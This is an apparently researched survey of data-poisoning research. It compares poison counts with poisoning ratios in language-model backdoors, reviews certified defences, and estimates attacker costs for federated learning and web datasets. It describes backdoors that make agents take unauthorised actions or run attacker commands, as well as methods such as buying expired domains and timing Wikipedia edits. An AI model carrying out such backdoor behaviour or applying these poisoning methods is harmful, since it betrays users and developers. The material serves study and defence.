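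The increase in loss usually shrinks even faster. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* proves that, for smooth losses with a well-defined minimum, a small poisoning ratio ε generally raises the loss on clean data in proportion to ε². This is because the weights move by a distance proportional to ε, and near the minimum the loss rises with the square of that distance. If the poison count stays fixed while the dataset grows tenfold, this increase falls to about a hundredth of its original size.

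The paper found that in actual pretraining runs, damage to the model's general quality followed ε^a, where the exponent a was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time. In smaller models, a started near 1 and fell towards 0 during training, so the ratio mattered less over time. In larger models, a rose above 1. These runs used higher ratios than most backdoor research, and the paper cautions that the law may not hold at very small ratios.

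The effect of planted opinions also seems to depend on the fraction of poisoned tokens. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data poisoned to favour one of two rival companies, using about 40 tokens per parameter. At a poisoning ratio of 0.1% of tokens, the smallest model was trained on about 2.6 million poisoned tokens and the largest on about 52 million, but before instruction tuning the shift in preference was roughly the same at every size. If the absolute number were decisive, the largest model should have shifted more, unless larger models need more poisoned tokens for the same shift. The experiment didn't vary the count and the fraction separately, so it can't rule that out.

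### When clean data strengthens the poison

Adding clean data can also help an attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) had a language model write lists of numbers while under an instruction to answer in German. They paired these lists with requests from a user named Michael and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on them. No list contained a German word, and after training on 5,000 of them the copy never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction, which lowered the poisoning ratio from 100% to 4.8%. The copy now answered Michael in German 72% of the time, and everyone else in English.

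In datasets of 30,000 lists, the backdoor was strongest when 30% of the lists were poisoned and absent when all or none were. Training for longer on the poisoned lists alone did not produce the backdoor, nor did replacing the clean lists with general instructions. The clean examples had to resemble the poisoned ones but lack the trigger.

Clarke and colleagues explain this as a problem of attribution. If every list comes with the name Michael, the model cannot tell whether the hidden tendency towards German belongs to the name or to the task of writing lists. Clean lists from other users show that it belongs to the name. In a simple regression model of this process, the share of the behaviour that the trigger produces is

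L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to changing its response to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values that Clarke and colleagues chose (a = 50, c = 1,500) and q = 1, the formula gives:

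| Clean examples | L with 500 poisoned | L with 5,000 poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 18% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 24% | 69% |
| 100,000 | 25% | 76% |
| 1,000,000 | 25% | 77% |

With enough clean data of the right kind, L approaches 1/(1 + c/n_p), which depends only on the poison count. This may explain why huge clean datasets leave a backdoor intact, though the researchers treat the formula as a hypothesis. They also found that at very low ratios, with less than one poisoned example per batch on average, more clean data weakened the backdoor again, which the formula doesn't account for.

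Their review of earlier work includes cases where clean data did weaken the poison. In one study of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between answers, a backdoor meant to work on any request failed when less than about 5% of the preference data was poisoned. The number of poisoned examples an attack needs is therefore not always nearly constant, even for backdoors.

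### More complex behaviour and later training

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects that 250 documents were enough only to make models produce gibberish, and that those models were much smaller than the leading ones. That number may not be enough to teach a complicated behaviour.

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder backdoor in a 4-billion-parameter model that carries out tasks on a computer. Once the date in its instructions reached a chosen year, the model was supposed to take an unauthorised action along with the requested one. The 161 fine-tuning runs used between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples and between 795 and 3,181 clean ones. The backdoor counted as installed if it worked on at least 90% of requests with the trigger.

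No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the poisoned behavior, even when those examples made up nearly half of the data. Installation became common from about 1,000 examples. Near the threshold, four runs with identical settings had success rates from 23% to 99.7%, so chance played a large part. The number of poisoned examples predicted installation much better than their fraction did, though the amount of clean data varied only fourfold.

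The ratio of poisoned to clean examples still affected whether the backdoor stayed hidden. Of the 36 backdoored models trained on no more poisoned than clean examples, 31 took the unauthorised action on at most 2% of requests without the trigger, compared with 7 of the 27 trained on more poisoned than clean examples. An attacker in this experiment thus needed at least 750 poisoned examples, making up no more than half of the training set.

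In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned the models' pretraining data and then trained the models further on clean data, as a developer would. The backdoor was meant to make the final model run a command chosen by the attacker. The researchers pretrained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They counted the attack as successful on a prompt if at least one of 32 attempts worked. When the trigger was an ordinary string that could appear in a user's request, the attack succeeded on 13% of prompts for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 52% for 1.7 billion and 93% for 4 billion.

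The amount of data was fixed, so this rise comes from model size alone. It supports the idea that larger models need fewer examples, which could offset the dilution in the experiment by Souly and colleagues.

The attack was much weaker with a rare string as the trigger. For the largest model, it succeeded on 20% of prompts in one run at a ratio of 0.1%, and on only 1.4% at 0.0005%. The lower ratio was still 2,500 documents, ten times the number that was enough for gibberish. But Hu and colleagues' documents were shorter, at about 200 tokens each compared with 1,680. The two attacks therefore used a similar amount of text, roughly 500,000 and 420,000 tokens, so a poison count, like a ratio, depends on whether one counts documents or tokens.

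The ordinary trigger also worked better than the rare one, which a theory based on rarity alone would not predict. But the two tests differed in more than rarity. The ordinary string was part of the user's own request, while the rare one was in a block of text attached to an unrelated task.

Souly and colleagues found that simulated post-training weakened or nearly eliminated the backdoors in the earlier paper, which Hu and colleagues describe as surviving post-training. They fine-tuned poisoned models on German questions with English answers to discourage the switch to German. This almost eliminated the backdoor in Pythia. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples cut the success rate to below 30%, although nearly 10,000 clean examples in the original fine-tuning had not prevented the backdoor. A small amount of clean data that targets the planted behaviour can therefore do more to counter a backdoor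 than a large amount of largely unrelated clean data.

Model size has no consistent effect on how well poison survives later training. Hu and colleagues' backdoor was strongest in their largest model, while the planted preferences between companies faded most in the largest models. The behaviours, triggers and training procedures all differed, so it is unclear which difference explains the opposite trends.

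### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) conjectures a limit on how many poisoned examples any defence can tolerate. Let N be the size of the training set, and let n be the number of clean examples the most data-efficient learner needs to classify a particular input correctly with some fixed probability. The conjectured limit is N/n, up to a constant factor. As a fraction of the training set, this is 1/n, however large N is. If n is 100, the limit is on the order of 100 examples out of 10,000, or 10,000 out of a million. This at first seems to contradict a constant count.

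The attacker in the conjecture knows the distribution of the clean data and can both insert and remove examples. The argument compares two worlds in which the input has different correct labels, as in Kearns and Li's proof. Let δ be the largest difference between any event's probabilities in the two worlds. A learner needs at least about 1/δ clean examples to tell the worlds apart. An attacker can make data from one world look exactly like data from the other by changing δN examples on average. If 1/δ examples are also enough for the best learner, then n is about 1/δ and the attacker needs about N/n changes. Wang, Levine and Feizi proved the conjecture for several simplified problems, including one where each class follows a bell curve around its own centre.

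In another of these problems, there are m equally common inputs with unrelated labels, so the learner can only memorise them. It needs on the order of m examples to have a good chance of seeing a particular input, and a training set of size N contains about N/m copies of that input. The attacker only has to overwhelm those copies, which gets harder as N grows because there are more of them.

More clean data may add no copies of an input that contains a rare trigger. If a language model only memorised what follows the trigger, the attacker would have no clean examples to outnumber, and the required number of poisoned documents would not grow with the corpus. This is only an analogy, because real models also generalise. A model trained on clean text will normally ignore an unfamiliar string, so n is finite and the conjectured limit still grows with N.

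The two results are compatible mainly because the conjecture limits how much poisoning the best possible defence can tolerate, whereas Souly and colleagues measured how much ordinary training tolerates with no defence. As a corpus grows, 250 documents fall further below N/n, so the conjecture allows for a defence that would stop them, though finding one that is practical to run may be difficult.

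### Guarantees stated as counts

Deep Partition Aggregation, a defence that Wang, Levine and Feizi discuss, guarantees a prediction against an absolute number of inserted or removed examples. It divides the training set into parts by a fixed rule, trains a separate model on each part and takes a majority vote. Each inserted or removed example affects only one part, so it can change only one vote. Suppose an operator splits 10,000 messages among 100 spam filters, and 90 of them classify a certain message correctly. The guarantee for that message covers up to 39 planted messages, because at least 51 filters would still classify it correctly.

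If the operator collects a million messages and keeps 100 in each part, there are 10,000 filters. If 9,000 of them are right, the guarantee rises to 3,999 planted messages, still about 0.4% of the data. The number of filters is N divided by the size of each part, and each part needs at least about n messages, so the tolerance grows as N/n. If the conjecture is true, then even with the most data-efficient learner, no defence can beat this by more than a constant factor. More data-efficient learners would then lead directly to better defences. Wang, Levine and Feizi doubled the guaranteed tolerance on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on a dataset of traffic signs just by changing the data augmentation, which creates altered copies of the training images.

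To outvote 250 poisoned documents in this way, a language-model developer would need at least 501 models, even if every clean one gave the right answer. Dividing 260 billion tokens among them would give each about 520 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a 26-million-parameter model, which is 500 times smaller than the 13-billion-parameter model.

Differential privacy also yields a guarantee for a number of examples. It adds random noise to training so that the result reveals little about any single example. In its basic form, changing one example can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, where ε is a privacy setting. Changing k examples one after another therefore gives

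P(outcome with k changes) ≤ e^(kε) · P(outcome without them)

If ε is 0.1 and a certain failure has a 1% chance after clean training, ten poisoned examples can raise that chance to at most 2.7%. With 47 or more, the bound exceeds 100% and so provides no guarantee.

The formula does not contain N, but a larger dataset lets the operator choose a smaller ε. For instance, an operator can privately publish the average of N numbers between 0 and 1 by adding noise of size about 1/ε to their sum, which causes an error of about 1/(εN) in the average. With a hundred times as much data, the operator can make ε a hundred times smaller and keep the same accuracy. The formula then gives the same protection against a hundred times as many poisoned examples, which is the same fraction of the larger dataset.

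## What it costs to control a given percentage

If an attack needs 1% of the clients, controlling that many can cost from about ten dollars to hundreds of millions, depending on how many clients there are and how carefully the server checks who they are. An operator therefore has to estimate this cost to judge whether anyone could afford the attack.

### Phones in a system with a billion users

Shejwalkar and colleagues compared the literature on availability attacks with the federated systems that companies run. Earlier studies assumed that 20% to 50% of the clients were malicious, usually in simulations of 50 to 100 clients that all took part in every round. For systems with thousands to billions of devices, Shejwalkar and colleagues think an attacker could realistically control at most 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning.

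The two limits differ because changing the data on a phone is easier than getting past its security to take control of the app.

Shejwalkar and colleagues arrived at these two attackers by elimination. They listed eight combinations of three properties: whether the attacker poisons data or updates, whether the attacker can see the shared model, and whether the attacker acts once or keeps adapting. An attacker who poisons updates controls the app and can therefore always see the model, which rules out two combinations. Three more make little sense because an attacker who can see the model has already broken into phones and would do better to send adaptive malicious updates. An attacker who cannot see the model has nothing to adapt to, which rules out another. This leaves a data poisoner who prepares the data once without seeing the model, and a model poisoner who sees the model and adapts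 each time the server selects a compromised phone.

A phone costs an estimated $25. For an app with a billion installations, even 0.01% of the clients is 100,000 phones. The table shows the purchase cost for systems of three sizes.

| Clients | 0.01% | 1% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | $2.5 million | $250 million | $6.25 billion |
| 1 million | $2,500 | $250,000 | $6.25 million |
| 10,000 | $25 | $2,500 | $62,500 |

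An attacker who adds new phones instead of taking over existing ones needs more phones to control the same share. Controlling 25% of the largest system this way would take 333 million phones and $8.3 billion.

Running the phones costs more, because the attacker has to unlock each one, avoid anti-malware software and pass Android's checks for tampering. The training code changes often, so the attacker may also need a team of engineers to keep the malicious version working. Shejwalkar and colleagues add that such a team could make money more directly, such as through stolen passwords, advertising fraud or ransomware. They think an attacker with more than 10% of the clients would most plausibly be an insider at the company that makes the app, who could probably also control the server and would not need a poisoning attack.

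### The damage at 0.1% and 0.01%

Shejwalkar and colleagues then tested attacks at these ratios on FEMNIST (handwritten characters), CIFAR-10 and Purchase (shopping records). The table shows the accuracy with plain averaging.

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% | Model poisoning by 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

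The FEMNIST figures are uncertain because, elsewhere in the paper, Shejwalkar and colleagues report losses of about five percentage points for data poisoning and two for model poisoning, which reverses the ranking of the two attacks.

They conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice. For model poisoning, this conclusion depends on how they measured accuracy. Their attacker multiplies the malicious update by an enormous number, so the model is ruined as soon as the server selects one compromised client. But they report the highest accuracy reached in any round, which can be from a round before that happens. In the FEMNIST experiment, the server made 25,000 selections (50 clients in each of 500 rounds). If 0.01% of clients were compromised, the server would select at least one of them in about 92% of runs. An operator who kept the last model instead of the best one could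 therefore end up with a useless model.

Real systems may give the model less time because they often select more clients per round. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that larger rounds strengthen model poisoning against plain averaging.

Simple defences prevented most of the damage. With norm bounding, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, no attack at a realistic ratio reduced accuracy by more than about one percentage point on any dataset. With 1% malicious clients, the reduction was still below one point in most settings. Shejwalkar and colleagues also ran the strongest model poisoning attacks for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% malicious clients. Accuracy was unaffected under Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean, and fell by less than five points under norm bounding. The researchers recommend norm bounding because it needs about as much computation as averaging, whereas Multi-Krum's computation grows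 with the square of the number of clients in a round.

Data poisoning has an even simpler remedy, which is to limit how much data each client can contribute. In the table's results for FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, each malicious client held about a thousand times as much data as an average honest one. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider a hundred times as much to be the realistic maximum. If the server enforces such a limit and uses a robust aggregation rule, data poisoning at realistic ratios has almost no effect. With plain averaging, the remaining damage depends on the dataset.

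### How firm are the limits?

The limits of 0.1% and 0.01% are order-of-magnitude estimates that Shejwalkar and colleagues took from surveys and expert discussions, including a Google workshop in 2020. Nobody counted compromised phones or asked what a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) of the required size would cost. The experts may well be right, but an operator should treat the figures as informed judgements rather than measurements.

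The argument about more profitable crimes applies mainly to criminals. Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves say that availability attacks matter because a company could gain by making a competitor's model slightly worse. Such a company has no interest in ransomware and might be able to afford $2.5 million for 100,000 phones.

A bigger weakness of the cost estimate is that it holds only if every malicious client needs a real phone. The paper excludes fake accounts because, in its view, a provider that cannot keep out millions of them should fix that before using federated learning. That is reasonable advice, but not every provider will follow it.

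The limits also don't apply to small systems. With 10,000 clients, one $25 phone is 0.01% of the population, and an attacker could reach 1% for $2,500. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, which had 1,000 clients, 0.01% is a tenth of a client, so the percentage can only measure how often a malicious client appears.

For consortia of up to a hundred institutions, Shejwalkar and colleagues base their case on contracts instead of prices. They argue that a model poisoner would have to break into a bank or hospital and stay undetected throughout training, or several members would have to risk legal action by colluding. They therefore tested only poisoned data from the institutions' customers, which had no effect even with plain averaging. However, a member that is dishonest from the start already has access and does not need to buy anything.

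### The percentages in later studies

Researchers have often cited this criticism but seldom adopted its numbers. In *BadSampler*, Liu, Wang and Yuan (2024) say they follow production settings, yet they let the attacker control up to 10% of the clients. Their attack doesn't alter the data. It trains the model mostly on examples that are hard for it, so the model fits its training data but gets worse on new data. The attacker needs permission only to read the data on a phone, which is easier to get than permission to change it.

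But the attacker must also replace the part of the program that picks training examples. Liu, Wang and Yuan suggest doing this while the system is being developed or maintained. The cost would then hardly depend on the number of phones, because one change to the app could reach all of them. Such an attacker resembles the insider whom Shejwalkar and colleagues exclude.

Evaluations from 2025 and 2026 still use high percentages. *Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) presents an attack that lowers accuracy to a level the attacker chooses in advance. *FIDELIS* (2025) presents a defence that uses a separate model to judge each update. The table compares their settings with those of two studies from 2026.

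| Study | Clients simulated | Malicious share | Same share of a billion phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* | 50 in the main tests | 5–20% | 50–200 million |
| *FIDELIS* | 50–150 | 5–45% | 50–450 million |
| *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* | 100 | 1–10% | 10–100 million |
| Mouri and colleagues | 10,000 | 1–30% | 10–300 million |

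*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* supports Shejwalkar and colleagues' conclusion that research overstates the danger. Under its more realistic conditions, several attacks that had looked reliable became unstable or visibly damaged the model's normal performance. It also notes that some experiments assume more malicious clients than they report. If each round samples ten of 100 clients, an attacker would need to control about 70 of the 100 to have at least four malicious clients in nearly every round.

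The range the paper calls practical, 1% to 10%, is 100 to 1,000 times the 0.01% that Shejwalkar and colleagues allow for model poisoning. The size of the simulation may be part of the reason, since one client in 100 is already 1%. Results for plain averaging still matter because only three of the 14 federated learning platforms in the paper's survey list a robust aggregation rule.

High percentages of malicious clients are more plausible in small systems. In a simulation with 10,000 clients, Mouri and colleagues tested a defence called SignGuard on the Purchase data. Their attack had an impact of about 22 points with 5% malicious clients and 73 with 20%. At $25 a phone, controlling those clients would cost $12,500 and $50,000 respectively. Controlling the same percentages of a billion phones would cost $1.25 billion and $5 billion.

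### Fake, compromised and mixed clients

In a Sybil attack, an attacker pretends to be many participants, which can be far cheaper than buying phones. The attacker can run many copies of an emulator, a program that imitates a phone, on one computer. Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, found that some papers assume the attacker has compromised under 1% of the real clients, while others assume the attacker has added over 10% in fake ones. Fake clients are cheap but have no real data to help the attacker design updates that get past a defence.

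Mozaffari and colleagues propose a mixed attack in which the attacker compromises a few real clients, trains an image generator on their data, and gives the generated images to many fake clients. The attacker uses these images to estimate what honest updates look like and designs the malicious updates accordingly.

To compare prices, they imagine an attacker who buys access to hijacked devices, such as cameras and routers, from the owner of a botnet. Each device costs $1. One in a hundred already runs the target application and holds real data, but the seller doesn't know which. For m malicious clients, of which m′ must be real, the costs are

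fake only: m dollars

compromised only: 100m dollars

mixed: max(100m′, m) dollars

The mixed attack costs the larger of the price of its real clients and the price of its fake ones, not the sum, because the attacker can turn devices without the application into fake clients. Someone who wants three real clients and 97 fake ones buys 300 devices for $300, expects to find three with the application, and installs it on 97 of the others. One real client and 99 fake ones cost $100, the same as 100 fake clients.

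On average, one device in a hundred runs the application. If the devices are independent, there is a 37% chance that none of a given hundred runs it, and the attacker would need 299 devices to be 95% sure of getting at least one that does. The prices are also only illustrative. If one device in ten ran the application, compromised clients would cost a tenth as much.

The next table shows the results for FEMNIST with 3,400 original clients, 5% malicious clients and norm bounding with a limit of 2.0.

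| Compromised clients | Fake clients | Cost | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 179 | $179 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 175 | $400 | 1.84 |
| 11 | 168 | $1,100 | 1.79 |
| 17 | 162 | $1,700 | 1.93 |
| 170 | 0 | $17,000 | 3.03 |

At the same ratio, compromised clients do about twice as much damage as fake ones but cost 95 times as much. An attacker with a fixed budget would therefore choose fake clients. For $1,458, less than a tenth of the price of the 170 compromised clients, an attacker could add 1,458 fake ones. These would make up 30% of all clients and reduce the model's performance by 17 points. Comparing attackers at an equal percentage favours compromised clients because it ignores their price.

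Multi-Krum changes the ranking because it rejects most crude fake updates. This is the result for CIFAR-10 with 1,000 original clients, 10% of the total malicious:

| Compromised clients | Fake clients | Cost | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 112 | $112 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 110 | $111 | 35.2 |
| 5 | 106 | $500 | 47.8 |
| 100 | 0 | $10,000 | 49.3 |

Using data from one real client makes the attack 27 times as damaging at almost the same cost. Adding 95 more real clients to the $500 attack costs another $9,500 and increases the damage by less than two points.

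These experiments also show that the case for simple defences depends heavily on keeping fake clients out. On CIFAR-10, with the norm limit at 2.0, 53 fake clients costing $53 reduced accuracy by 44 points. A stricter limit of 0.5 cut the drop to eight points, but lowered accuracy without any attack from 84% to 79%. A fixed limit also protects less as training goes on, because honest updates shrink as the model improves, while malicious ones stay at the limit and make up a growing part of the average. Shejwalkar and colleagues found norm bounding sufficient at 1% or less, so their recommendation doesn't conflict with these results, but a provider has to be confident that an attacker cannot get to 5%.

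*Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) lets each malicious client create five to nine fake ones. In a system of 100 clients, four attackers with five fake clients each would control 24 of 120, or 20%, if the server counted the fake clients as separate participants. The paper's stated share of 4% excludes the fake clients. Adding attackers or giving each attacker more fake clients made the attack more successful, but adding attackers helped more directly because each brought additional real data.

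### Buying a share of a web dataset

To poison web data, an attacker has to control pages that developers will download, for instance by buying expired domains. Carlini and colleagues worked out what this would cost for ten image datasets, most of which pair web addresses with captions. The buyer of a domain can replace its images but not the captions.

Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain, checked which expired ones were for sale, and ranked those by images per dollar. At July 2023 prices, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of any of the ten datasets for under $60 a year. The table shows what $1,000 would buy in five of them.

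| Dataset | Images | On expired domains | Share for $1,000, at least | Number of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 232,000 |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 747,000 |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 204,000 |
| Conceptual 12M | 12 million | 1.19% | 0.12% | 14,000 |
| FaceScrub | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 600 |

For $1,000, an attacker can buy the largest share of images in FaceScrub but the largest number in COYO-700M. If an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned examples, like the backdoor that took 250 documents, the dataset where the attacker controls a higher percentage may be the worse target.

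The cost per image rises because the attacker first buys the domains with the most images per dollar. For LAION-400M, the first $60 buys about 41,000 images at 0.15 cents each, and the next $940 buys about 163,000 more at nearly 0.6 cents each. Only 0.71% of the dataset was on expired domains, so even an attacker with unlimited money could not have reached 1% by buying them.

An attack may need particular images rather than whichever are cheapest. Carlini and colleagues looked for captions in LAION-400M that suited their target and whose images an attacker could control for $1,000 in total. They then replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, in their own copy. A model trained on this copy misclassified a chosen image in 60% of attempts. Attacks meant to get a harmless image flagged as unsafe succeeded over 90% of the time. Such an attacker pays up to a dollar per image, which may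 be hundreds of times the price of the cheapest images, and controls a much smaller but more useful share of the dataset.

An attacker needs good timing rather than money to poison training data from Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo malicious edits within minutes, but developers train on official snapshots of the English edition, which Wikipedia made twice a month. Carlini and colleagues showed that the snapshot process copied articles in a predictable order. An attacker could therefore edit an article just before it was copied, and the edit would remain in the snapshot after volunteers had removed it from the site.

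The poisoning ratio also depends on what other training data the developer uses. Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model, but only 1.5% of a later collection called the Pile. An attacker who altered 1% of Wikipedia's text would do the same work in both cases, but the poisoning ratio would be at least 0.75% for BERT and 0.015% for the Pile.

Some of these weaknesses have since been fixed. Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten datasets and supplied a patch for the most popular download program. Six of the datasets adopted the recommended check, which compares a digital fingerprint of each downloaded file with the original. But three large datasets that appeared after the paper's first version (MMC4, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC) came without fingerprints, and $1,000 would buy control of at least 0.01% to 0.02% of each. Fingerprints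 also help only if download programs check them, and nearly all third-party programs for two older face datasets with fingerprints did not.

Carlini and colleagues searched two of the datasets for signs of past attacks of this kind and found none, so low cost alone is poor evidence of how often attacks happen.

### Costs that the percentage leaves out

An attacker's skill can matter more than another hundred clients. In one comparison, Mozaffari and colleagues gave the attacker five compromised and 106 fake clients, at a cost of $500. Accuracy under Multi-Krum fell by 6.5 points when the fake clients used copies of the stolen images, and by 47.8 points when they used images from a diffusion image generator. The ratio and the price of the devices were the same in both cases, and the only difference was that the attacker knew more about what honest data looks like in the second.

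The cost also depends on how long the attack lasts. The buyer of an expired domain has to keep paying for it until the victim downloads the dataset, which may be years away. A model poisoner has to control the phones throughout training, while a data poisoner can prepare the data once and leave. The Sybil attackers in the 2025 study were active only in the last 50 rounds. A real attacker who did the same could rent a botnet for less time, but would have to know when training would end.

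For fake accounts, much of the cost comes before the first one works. If F is the one-time cost of building the software and c the cost of each account, m accounts cost

F + c · m

Suppose the fixed cost F is $200,000 and the cost per account c is $1. A hundred accounts then cost $200,100, and 100,000 accounts cost $300,000, so the attacker gets a thousand times as many clients for about 50% more money. Once the software exists, going from 0.01% to 5% of a small system is almost free. An operator who has found a few automated accounts therefore has little reason to assume there are only a few.

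Detection reduces this advantage. Accounts that run the same software tend to share features, and an operator who finds one such feature can remove all the accounts at once. The operator can also raise c, the cost per account, by accepting updates only from devices verified as genuine phones. If that forces the attacker to buy a $25 phone for every account, the 100,000 accounts cost $2.7 million instead of $300,000.
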